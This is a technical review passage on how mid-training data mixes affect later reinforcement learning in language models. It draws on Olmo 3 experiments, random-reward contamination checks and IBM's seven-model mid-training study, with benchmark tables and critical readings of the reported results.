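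OLMo 2, the previous generation, also had a mid-training stage, aimed mostly at mathematics. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), OLMo 2's developers tried several orderings of the data, then merged the resulting models at 7 and 13 billion parameters but kept a single run at 1 billion. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Olmo 3's mathematics tests from 12.7 to 41.7.

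### What went into the mix

The mix totals almost exactly 100 billion tokens, so the figures below are also percentages.

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | high-quality pages from pretraining, plus a new crawl of scientific and educational sites |
| Code | 20.0 | educational code, half of it with a missing middle to fill in, and rewritten Python |
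| Mathematics | 19.2 | synthetic problems and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Reddit, Wikipedia and web text turned into questions |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | nine sets of long solutions generated by other models |
| Instruction data | 6.1 | Flan and Tülu 3, two existing collections |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | a filtered part of the pretraining PDFs |

Olmo 3 had slightly more reasoning traces than the roughly 6 billion tokens in OctoThinker's Long branch, but mixed them into five times as much other text. About a tenth of Olmo 3's traces came from a set that Ettinger and colleagues built around the habits that Gandhi and colleagues had linked to success in RL. For some examples, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini wrote solutions in which a realistic mistake is noticed and corrected. Other examples show how to work backwards from an answer or judge how hard a problem is. Olmo 3, like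 OctoThinker, therefore learned its reasoning habits from stronger models. In a small test, the set from Ettinger and colleagues raised the model's score on MATH by about 14 points over a baseline already rich in mathematics and code.

The mix includes rewritten versions of both web corpora that Wang and colleagues had compared on Llama. FineMath-4plus and some recent pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro were rewritten with Qwen3, because data rewritten with Llama would have come with Llama's licence. The original corpora looked almost equally useful in the Olmo tests, where FineMath-4plus added 1.2 points on MATH per billion tokens and MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max added 1.4. The rewritten FineMath added 4.3. The two original corpora had also looked similar on Llama until RL produced a large gap between them.

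The format of the instruction data also mattered. When Ettinger and colleagues kept the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, the model printed these tokens in its answers. This broke the automatic grading, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. Using ordinary text instead of the special tokens caused only a small drop. They removed the chat formatting and separated the messages with blank lines. A base model that printed the special tokens could have started RL with almost no rewarded answers, however good its mathematics was.

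### How Ettinger and colleagues chose the mix

Olmo 3 tested individual data sets with short runs called microanneals. A typical run trained a pretrained checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text while the learning rate fell. A comparison run used 10 billion tokens of web text alone, so the difference between the two showed what the candidate data added beyond the effect of more training. For mathematics, Olmo 3 tested 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

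The Olmo 3 team then tested promising sources in five rounds of full 100-billion-token trials. After each trial, they measured the base model, then measured it again after a quick SFT run. Between the first and third rounds, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 50.7 but the score after SFT barely moved, from 35.2 to 35.3, so the base score alone would have made the third mix look like clearer progress than it was. The fifth round reached 53.1 and 37.3, even though by then the team had removed text that matched the benchmarks.

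They also ran two deliberately lopsided mixes:

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| No question-answer or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| No mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |

Leaving out the questions and instructions raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points but lowered each of the two general measures by more than 7. A single data set could have the same effect. TinyMATH, a set of new problems modelled on the MATH training problems, raised the MATH score by about 13 points with just over a billion tokens, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking" and saw more of it with data sets that imitated the target tests more closely.

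Adding reasoning traces and instruction data together did not have this drawback. In a trial on an intermediate mix, replacing them with other text lowered the average base score from 50.7 to 48.8 and the math score from 48.7 to 43.1, and no category improved.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the merged model scored 69.7. Early experiments showed no similar gain for the 7-billion-parameter model, so it comes from a single run. Its mathematics score rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after mid-training, then fell to 54.4 when they extended the context window. They accepted the loss because reasoning models write long answers. RL on this base model allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, twice the length of the original window.

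### RL-Zero

None of these trials included RL. The full reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, goes through RL, but only after SFT on 45 billion tokens, more than five times the reasoning data in the mid-training mix. That much SFT could hide a difference between two mid-training mixes or make up for a poor one. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model. Any difference between two base models after the same RL must then come from their earlier training or from chance.

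For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues collected 13,314 problems from public sets. They grouped similar problems and kept one from each group, removed any that overlapped with the training data or the tests, and dropped those that the final base model solved in all eight attempts. Training ran for 2,000 steps of a modified GRPO, with 32 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Like DAPO, the system replaces unanimous groups of rollouts, but it draws new problems continuously instead of generating a large surplus in advance.

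The 7-billion-parameter model improved rapidly on AIME for the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly. A revised version levelled off at about 50%. Its scores were close to those of DAPO, which started from a Qwen model more than four times as large and trained for about ten times as many steps. Its pass@32 on AIME also rose, so RL did more than make the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

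The revision bears on the disagreement over how RL should treat answers cut off by the token limit. The first version followed DAPO and excluded them from the update. The revised version counted them as failures and raised the limit from about 12,000 tokens to 16,000. It learned more slowly at first but ended higher, and Ettinger and colleagues found that excluding cut-off answers had made responses longer and training less stable. This agrees with the OctoThinker experience that a model needs some pressure to finish, but the revision made both changes at once, so the runs do not show how much each contributed.

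### Two base models under the same RL

Ettinger and colleagues used RL-Zero to compare two early mid-trained models. One model's answers grew longer during RL, and its mathematics reward rose further than that of the other model, whose answers stayed about the same length. They attribute the difference to "insufficient reasoning data" in the weaker model's mid-training mix, and infer from its flat response length that it had not learned to backtrack or check its work.

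The result agrees with the experiments on Llama, but the evidence is weak. Ettinger and colleagues show the gap in training curves but do not state its size, how many reasoning tokens each mix contained, or what else differed. Their explanation also relies on length, which Llama's collapse had shown to be a poor measure of reasoning. Counting the habits directly, as Gandhi and colleagues did, would have been more convincing.

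A better test would use the two mixes that differed only in their reasoning traces and instruction data, run RL-Zero on several copies of each, and measure the effects of the traces and the instruction data separately. Outside researchers can do this kind of work on open models. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model trained on, reran mid-training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Starting from the public pretraining checkpoint, it trained on 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. It then applied the same SFT, DPO and RL to the altered model and a control.

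Other studies of OLMo checkpoints have tested whether base scores predict the results of RL. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found two checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with OLMo 2's architecture, trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. It found that base performance did predict how well RL worked, and that targeted pretraining data mattered more for RL than model size.

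These findings are compatible. Over a whole training run, checkpoints that score higher usually gain more from RL. But a score of 3.5% is close to the test's floor, where two models can differ a great deal in ways the test is too hard to show. Wang and colleagues also saw hidden differences at higher scores.

The kind of mid-training also affects whether an early advantage lasts. *ReMiT* (2026) used an RL-trained model to set each token's weight in mid-training. On OLMo-1B, the gains lasted through SFT, DPO and RL. Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's token probabilities, gave an early lead that faded in the later stages.

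### Random rewards as a check for contamination

RL can appear to teach reasoning when it only brings out memorised test answers. To check for this, Ettinger and colleagues repeated RL-Zero with random rewards, giving each rollout a 0 or a 1 regardless of its answer. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, and the expected advantage is zero for both correct and wrong answers. Olmo 3's benchmark scores stayed flat or fell.

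This was worth checking because RL with random rewards greatly improves some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model had probably seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved a great deal when RL rewarded incorrect answers, and took this as strong initial evidence of contamination. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B did not improve.

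Olmo 3's scores stayed flat under random rewards, so the RL-Zero gains are unlikely to have come from running GRPO regardless of what it rewarded. The flat scores are weaker evidence that the training data was clean, because a model can train on test questions without scoring higher on them. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their mid-training sources, yet the model trained on the contaminated data scored worse on GSM8K than the one trained on the cleaned data, probably because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. Their direct search for overlapping text is therefore better evidence of a clean mix than the random-reward run.

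Mao and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that the effect of random rewards varies enormously from run to run. They took OLMo 2 7B at the end of pretraining and again 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets with the same random rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
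|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Someone who tried this only once would most likely have concluded that random rewards do nothing. Ruling out such gains in Olmo 3 would take many runs.

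Contamination can't easily explain the gains either, because the test problems were newly generated. Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. With no question in the prompt, the model had no memorised answer to recall, so training probably strengthened a general habit of writing out solutions. The model would have learned this habit from OLMo 2's mid-training data, which included many synthetic problems in the same GSM8K style as the test problems.

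The table also shows that a larger number of mixed groups can't be the only reason mid-training helps RL. Both checkpoints trained on identical answers with identical rewards, and the one from mid-training still gained more on average. Mid-training had changed how the model responded to the same updates as well as what it wrote. The comparison in the last two rows is the more reliable of the two, because a single run accounts for most of the average in the second row.

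### Starting RL after SFT or after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues also compared two starting points for RL further along, in the 7-billion-parameter Think model. One had only SFT behind it. The other had SFT and then DPO on pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each then went through 1,000 steps of RL. The average covers ten benchmarks:

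| Training before RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The DPO model started RL 2.6 points ahead of the SFT model and finished 2.2 points ahead. RL added slightly more to the SFT model, 1.8 points against 1.4, so DPO gave a better final model without increasing the gain from RL. After DPO, RL improved instruction-following by more than 6 points but slightly lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

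The DPO model had higher pass@k on AIME than the SFT model for k up to 32, even though its entropy was lower. A model can lose entropy by dropping bad approaches while keeping several good ones, so the lower entropy did not mean that RL had fewer correct solutions to find.

The scores come from one evaluation run, and a third of the final gap comes from a single benchmark, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each model also trained on RL problems filtered specifically for it, though the SFT model did about as well with the other model's problems. The comparison covers only 1,000 steps, which is too few to show where either model would have ended up. When Ettinger and colleagues continued RL on the 32-billion-parameter Think model for another 21 days, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Both starting points shared the same mid-training,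 so the comparison is evidence about the order of post-training stages but can't show which mid-training mix is best.

Preference training also affected later RL through response length. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the DPO data to favour shorter answers. This initially lowered the model's scores on mathematics tests, but after RL it did better than a version without the adjustment, and its training was more stable. They suggest that a more concise model could make better use of the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer during RL.

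## One mid-training recipe on seven base models

The experiments on Llama and Olmo each used one model family, so they don't show whether the same data would help a different one. Runwal and colleagues, at IBM, gave seven base models from four families the same mid-training recipe, which they call PRISM. Five are ordinary transformers: IBM's Granite-3.3 (8 billion parameters) and Granite-4 Micro (3 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small (24 billion). The other two, Granite-4-H Micro (3 billion) and Nvidia's Nemotron-H (8 billion), are hybrids that use Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text, in place of some attention layers, which compare each token with all earlier ones.

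Each model trained on about 27 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The study compared three mixes: mathematics alone, mathematics with code, and mathematics with code and science. Every mix also contained educational web pages, to limit forgetting.

### Scores before RL

The table gives each model's scores before and after mid-training on the mix with all three subjects. The mathematics score is the average of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The code score is the average of LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, a set of competition programming problems. The science score is from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

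| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
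| Mistral-Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

Every model improved, by 17 to 41 points in mathematics and 6 to 11 in code. This is good evidence that the recipe isn't specific to one family or architecture. Model size mattered surprisingly little. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, ended slightly below Granite-3.3, which has 8 billion.

Runwal and colleagues claim science gains of 6 to 13 points across all models, but only the three Granite models had gains in that range. Scores for Llama and the two Mistral models barely changed or fell, while Nemotron-H rose by 28 points from a score of 4.2.

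Nemotron-H's score of 4.2% is far below the 25% or so that blind guessing would earn on GPQA's four-option questions. A model can only score that low if it usually fails to give an answer that the grader recognises, so most of Nemotron-H's gain could come from learning to give one. A sample from Granite-3.3 shows how this happens. Given a multiple-choice question about algae and oxygen loss, the mid-trained model kept adding new options to the list, wrote out the correct answer, then invented a user who asked the question again. It repeated this until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. After RL, it answered the same question in 811 tokens.

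The study tested all three mixes on Granite-3.3. Mathematics data alone raised the mathematics average from 9.0 to 36.4 but left code at 2.8 and lowered science to 17.3. Adding code data raised code to 10.7 and mathematics to 45.0, and then adding science data raised mathematics to 48.8 and science to 29.1. Data from one subject can therefore help with another, but not reliably, since adding science data on Llama lowered the mathematics average slightly, from 38.0 to 36.4.

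### RL with and without mid-training

For RL, Runwal and colleagues used a version of GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. To choose the problems, they had a mid-trained Granite-3.3 try each candidate 16 times. They kept 19,000 mathematics problems that it solved exactly once, plus 7,000 code and 17,000 science problems that it solved at least once. They trained every model on this set.

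Mid-training produced most of the improvement. On Llama, Granite-3.3 and Mistral-7B, it raised the overall average (the mean of mathematics, code and science) by 14 to 18 points, and RL added another 9 to 12. The finished models averaged between 29.7 and 41.8. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* misreports those final scores as an advantage of 29 to 42 points over models trained with RL alone. The actual gain was 22 to 31 points, measured against the original base models without RL.

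Four of the models also went through RL without any mid-training. Granite-3.3 improved on MATH500, code and science but never passed 1.5% on AIME 2024 or 0.6% on AIME 2025. When mid-training came before RL, it reached about 41% and 32%. At the end of RL, the version without mid-training was about 37 points behind in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. Llama and Mistral-7B also stayed near zero on AIME, and their science scores fell below their starting levels. Only Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME, perhaps because its pretraining had included more mathematics.

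The comparison puts the base models at a disadvantage because the mathematics problems were chosen to suit a mid-trained model. A problem that a model solves one time in 16 produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers 64% of the time, but the original Granite may have solved many of these problems too rarely to give GRPO much signal. Runwal and colleagues say they used one problem set to keep the models comparable, and that selecting problems for each model would probably give better results. A fairer test would start the base models on easier problems.

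The direction of the result is still believable, because Llama learned less than Qwen even when Rahman and colleagues chose problems that each model could sometimes solve. But the 37-point gap in mathematics combines the benefit of mid-training with the effect of problems that were too hard, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

A second set of RL problems contained 19,000 from each subject, including code problems that the mid-trained Granite had failed in all 16 attempts. Scores on mathematics and code were about the same as with the first set. The pass rate on the failed code problems rose steadily during RL, which the study cites as evidence that RL expanded what the model could solve. It may have, but a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally before RL.

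Two later studies examined whether the lead from mid-training lasts on tasks where the model acts as an agent. *MidTool* (2026) mid-trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tool use. These models earned higher rewards than the original models early in RL. The original models later narrowed the gap, but the mid-trained models stayed clearly ahead on separate benchmarks, so similar training rewards did not mean the models were equally good. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that mid-training gave a lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and that the lead remained after both SFT and 20 steps of RL. Twenty steps are too few to show whether mid-training made RL itself more effective.

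### Science in mid-training or in RL

On three models, the study varied whether science data appeared in mid-training, in RL, in both or in neither. Mathematics and code were always present. These are the overall averages after RL:

| Model | No science | Only in RL | Only in mid-training | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 36.16 | 35.95 | 41.76 | 40.16 |
| Llama-3.1 | 25.90 | 26.38 | 28.76 | 29.69 |
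| Mistral-7B | 31.48 | 30.77 | 35.05 | 35.14 |

Adding science data to mid-training raised the average by 3 to 6 points, while adding it to RL changed the average by less than 2 points in either direction. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters most in mid-training.

Almost all of the difference in the average comes from science, which makes up a third of it. When science data in mid-training raised Granite-3.3's average by 5.60 points, its GPQA score rose by 17.3 points and its code average by 0.6, while its mathematics average fell by 1.2. Neither choice made much difference to mathematics or code, and the experiment never left either subject out of mid-training before RL. It shows that science data worked better in mid-training than in RL, which may not be true of every subject.

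RL also provided much less science training than mid-training did. It used 17,000 science problems and gave a single right-or-wrong reward per answer, while mid-training had the model predict every token of a much larger body of science text. This difference probably explains the result, because a reward can strengthen a fact that the model sometimes recalls but can't supply one it has never learned.

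The GPQA scores show how much of the difference existed before RL. All the models in this table had the same RL, on mathematics and code only:

| Model | Mid-training mix | Before RL | After RL | Gain in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mathematics and code | 19.0 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| Granite-3.3 | With science | 29.1 | 52.9 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | Mathematics and code | 19.5 | 23.1 | 3.5 |
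| Llama-3.1 | With science | 21.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics and code | 16.0 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | With science | 24.1 | 40.9 | 16.8 |

After identical RL, the models that had trained on science data were ahead by 11 to 17 points. Each model's best pipeline beat the one that never used science data by about 13 to 17 points. The study highlights a larger figure, 17 to 28 points, because it measures how much GPQA scores rose during RL. Granite-3.3's score rose by 16.5 points during RL with no science data at any stage, so most of the 17-to-28-point rise can't be credited to the mid-training mix.

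On Llama, including science data in the mix raised scores by 1.5 points before RL and by 11 points afterwards. In mathematics on Mistral-7B, the mix with science was 12 points ahead before RL but level with the other mix afterwards. Anyone choosing between the mixes by their scores before RL would have underestimated the difference on Llama and overestimated it on Mistral-7B. Base scores would have been similarly misleading in OctoThinker.

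Answer format may explain part of the GPQA gains. Five of the six scores before RL are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the RL stage penalised repetition and failure to stop. A model could gain several points just by finishing its answers. Format is less likely to explain the gap between the two mixes, at least on Granite-3.3. Adding 17,000 science problems to RL gave that model plenty of practice at answering them, but its score only rose from 35.5 to 35.7.

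Each score comes from its run's best checkpoint, which inflates the results of noisy runs. Differences of about a point are too small to interpret, but the gaps of 11 to 17 points on three models are large enough to interpret.

### What the models lost

The web pages in the mix did not prevent all forgetting. On Granite-3.3, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell by about 5 points with every mix. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, also fell.

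The overall average on six general tests nevertheless rose slightly, from 66.15 to 66.48, because the gain on GSM8K, one of the six, outweighed the losses on the others. On Mistral-Small, the GSM8K gain was too small to offset the losses, and the average fell from 74.98 to 69.52. The claim that the recipe preserves general performance is therefore too strong. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study can't show whether mid-training made safety training easier or harder.

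Performance dropped most on long documents, as measured by RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, Granite-3.3's score fell from 59.09 before mid-training to 6.46 after it, although its score at 8,000 tokens improved. Mid-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the model was not trained on longer ones during this stage.

Runwal and colleagues tried two repairs, separately and together: 1,000 steps of training on long sequences, and merging, which sets each weight to 15% of its original value plus 85% of its mid-trained value.

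| Version of Granite-3.3 | RULER at 128k | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Mid-trained on mathematics and code | 6.5 | 45.0 | 10.7 |
| Mid-trained, then long sequences | 38.4 | 42.6 | 25.5 |
| Mid-trained, then merged | 11.3 | 42.1 | 10.9 |
| Mid-trained, merged, then long sequences | 42.2 | 44.5 | 25.5 |

The best version recovered to 42.16, about 71% of the original score. The extra training did more than restore part of the lost score, because it also used a lot of code, including examples with longer reasoning, and the code average more than doubled. But the GPQA score fell from 19.0 to 15.8.

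A developer who controls the whole pipeline can avoid much of this by extending the context last, as Olmo 3 did. IBM Research reports that mid-training worked best on models that had already learned to handle long text, as most open models have by the time they are released. Yet IBM's own Granite 4.1 was trained in the opposite order, according to Hugging Face's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, with two phases of mid-training before a phase that extended the context to 512,000 tokens. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes mid-training for the successor too, but doesn't compare the model with a version that skipped it.

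All the mid-training here took place in a separate stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares using a separate stage with mixing the same data into pretraining or RL.

### How much data was enough

To test the size of the budget, the study trained Granite-4 Micro on different amounts of the mix of mathematics and code:

| Tokens (billions) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
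| 0 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 10.5 | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| 15.7 | 42.1 | 9.0 |
| 26.2 | 42.2 | 8.7 |
| 31.5 | 42.4 | 7.6 |

Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from the first 16 billion tokens, and code performance peaked at 10 billion. Runwal and colleagues conclude that this model gets most of the benefit within 15 to 27 billion tokens.

That holds for scores before RL, the only ones measured here. OctoThinker's base scores also stopped rising, between 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training, but its scores after RL kept improving. Running RL from each of the four Granite checkpoints would show whether Granite's scores after RL keep improving too. For now, 27 billion tokens is a sensible budget for raising base scores, but it is untested as a budget for preparing a model for RL.

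Training on longer sequences helped more than training on more tokens. With all three subjects in the mix and a similar number of tokens, increasing the sequence length from 8,192 to about 16,000 raised Granite-4 Micro's AIME 2024 score from 27.2 to 31.8 and its GPQA score from 34.3 to 38.9. Doubling the length again added little. The first increase likely helped partly because the shorter limit had cut off many of the long reasoning traces before they reached an answer.

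### Longer and more confident answers

Mid-training changed how the models wrote as well as how often they were right. In one sample problem, 60% of the cars at a dealership are hybrids, and 40% of the hybrids have a single headlight. The other 216 hybrids do not, so there are 600 cars in total. The original Granite-3.3 wrote a short program containing the correct equation, but it had no way to run the program and answered 360. After mid-training, it worked through the algebra in 933 tokens, checked the result against the question and answered 600.

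To measure this more widely, Runwal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 200 MATH500 problems, with a limit of 7,680 tokens. They also recorded the average negative log-probability, $-\log p$, of the tokens the model wrote. A lower value means the model gave those tokens a higher probability.

| Model | Stage | Pass rate | Median tokens | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
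| Granite-3.3 | Original | 16.9% | 120 | 0.382 |
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-trained | 75.5% | 2,254 | 0.138 |
| Granite-3.3 | After RL | 79.5% | 1,700 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1 | Original | 2.6% | 158 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1 | Mid-trained | 43.1% | 1,052 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1 | After RL | 64.6% | 1,188 | 0.267 |
| Nemotron-H | Original | 66.6% | 452 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-trained | 61.6% | 1,928 | 0.150 |
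| Nemotron-H | After RL | 83.0% | 1,780 | 0.127 |

Mid-training made the answers long. RL then shortened them on Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H and lengthened them slightly on Llama. A model can therefore learn during RL without its responses getting longer. If it already writes long solutions, it may improve by using fewer unnecessary tokens.

Nemotron-H got worse after mid-training and then much better after RL. The study suggests that the original model was already good at reaching answers directly, that its new habit of long reasoning interfered with this, and that RL resolved the conflict. But in another test from the same study, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, mid-training raised Nemotron-H's MATH500 score from 49.5% to 76.6%, which casts doubt on this explanation. The two tests used different prompts and different numbers of problems, so the token limit can't be the only reason their results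 differ, but the drop seems to depend on the test setup.

The same applies to Llama. RL added 21.5 points in the short test but less than 4 in the long one, where the score rose from 73.5% to about 77%. RL may have partly trained Llama to finish within a few thousand tokens, which is useful but isn't the same as solving more problems.

The last column records negative log-probability, which differs from entropy. It depends only on the token the model wrote, while entropy averages over every token the model might have written. The two agree on average if the model samples from its full distribution, but here the sampling settings favoured likely tokens and removed the least likely ones. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Under these settings, the model would always write the likelier token, and the recorded value would be 0.11.

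Longer answers also contain more text that is easy to predict, such as restated conditions and copied numbers. This could partly explain the fall from 0.382 to 0.138 on Granite-3.3, even if the model was just as uncertain at the decisive steps. Still, a model can look much more confident after mid-training and continue to learn from RL. The original Llama was the least confident model and among those that gained least.

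Correct answers had lower values than wrong ones, so confidence gave some indication of accuracy. The final Nemotron-H model was right more often than the original, but its confidence was a weaker indication of accuracy. The original model averaged 0.040 on correct answers and 0.258 on wrong ones, while after RL the averages were 0.112 and 0.137.

### What changed in the weights

The study then compared the weights of each model before and after each stage. It counts a parameter as changed if its value moved by more than 1%, and measures the overall change in a weight matrix W as

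$$\delta(W) = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} \rVert_2}{\lVert W_{\text{old}} \rVert_2}.$$

| Stage | Granite-3.3, changed | Granite-3.3, δ | Nemotron-H, changed | Nemotron-H, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 90.7% | 0.175 | 97.3% | 0.112 |
| RL after mid-training | 4.1% | 0.0003 | 6.5% | 0.0003 |
| RL without mid-training | 4.0% | 0.0004 | 5.8% | 0.0002 |

Mid-training moved the weights about 580 times as far as RL did on Granite-3.3 and 370 times as far on Nemotron-H. Bharat Runwal, the lead author, told IBM Research that the two stages work through "fundamentally different mechanisms".

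The learning rates and step counts alone could produce a gap of about this size. Both stages use AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Mid-training had a peak learning rate 100 times higher and ran for 25 times as many steps. If successive steps partly cancel, as in a random walk, the distance the weights move grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a ratio of 100 × √25, or 500. Running both stages with the same learning rate and number of steps would show how much of the gap remains.

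RL is known to change only a small share of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that at least 68.5% of weights were unchanged in every model it examined. Using a measure that better accounts for how computers round weights, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

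In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but most of the updates are lost to rounding. Models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value, and at typical RL learning rates most single updates are smaller than that. Larger weights need larger updates to change in BF16, so the 5% that moved are probably mostly weights close to zero.

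Training a small set of weights can still give most of the improvement from RL. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own answers were to each weight before RL began. They then trained only the 0.1% of weights to which the answers were most sensitive. This gave 85% of the improvement that full training gave on MATH500, far more than training a random 0.1% did. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, much smaller than the models in the IBM study.

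As the last two rows of the table show, RL changed about as many weights, by similar amounts and in similar parts of the network, with or without mid-training. Yet only the mid-trained models improved a great deal. Runwal and colleagues infer that mid-training changes a model's starting weights so that the same kind of RL update becomes useful.

Two updates of the same size can change a model's weights in different directions. Mid-training with and without science moved Granite-3.3 almost equally far, with δ at 0.175 and 0.177, but the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The study doesn't report this comparison for RL from the two starting points. Because AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradient, weak and noisy rewards can move weights about as far as informative ones. RL on the original models may therefore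 have moved the weights the same distance, with much less of that movement improving the model.

The learning rate, which fell steadily throughout, can also explain the timing of the changes. Most of the movement took place in the first 200 to 400 steps, and Nemotron-H's attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. If the learning rate reached zero at step 1,000, the schedule alone would put between 64% and 89% of the distance in the first 400 steps, depending on how much successive updates cancel out.

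The study also compared the models' internal activations on the same texts, using a similarity score called CKA. A score of 1 means that two models arrange the texts in the same way. Comparing models before and after RL gave scores above 0.998 in every layer. Comparing them before and after mid-training gave 0.63 in Granite-3.3's last layer on mathematics problems, and 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H. These results fit the idea that mid-training prepares a model for RL, but they don't test it. A model whose weights have changed by 0.03% will almost inevitably have similar activations, so the high scores after RL add little to the weight comparison.

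The other measurement tested models made by blending the weights of successive checkpoints. Granite-3.3's pass rate rose without any sharp dip, from 17% for the original model to 76% for the mid-trained model and 80% for the RL model. Llama's went from 3% to 44% to 66%. The checkpoints therefore lie on a smooth path, but this doesn't explain why RL can follow that path from the mid-trained model yet can't find it from the original one.

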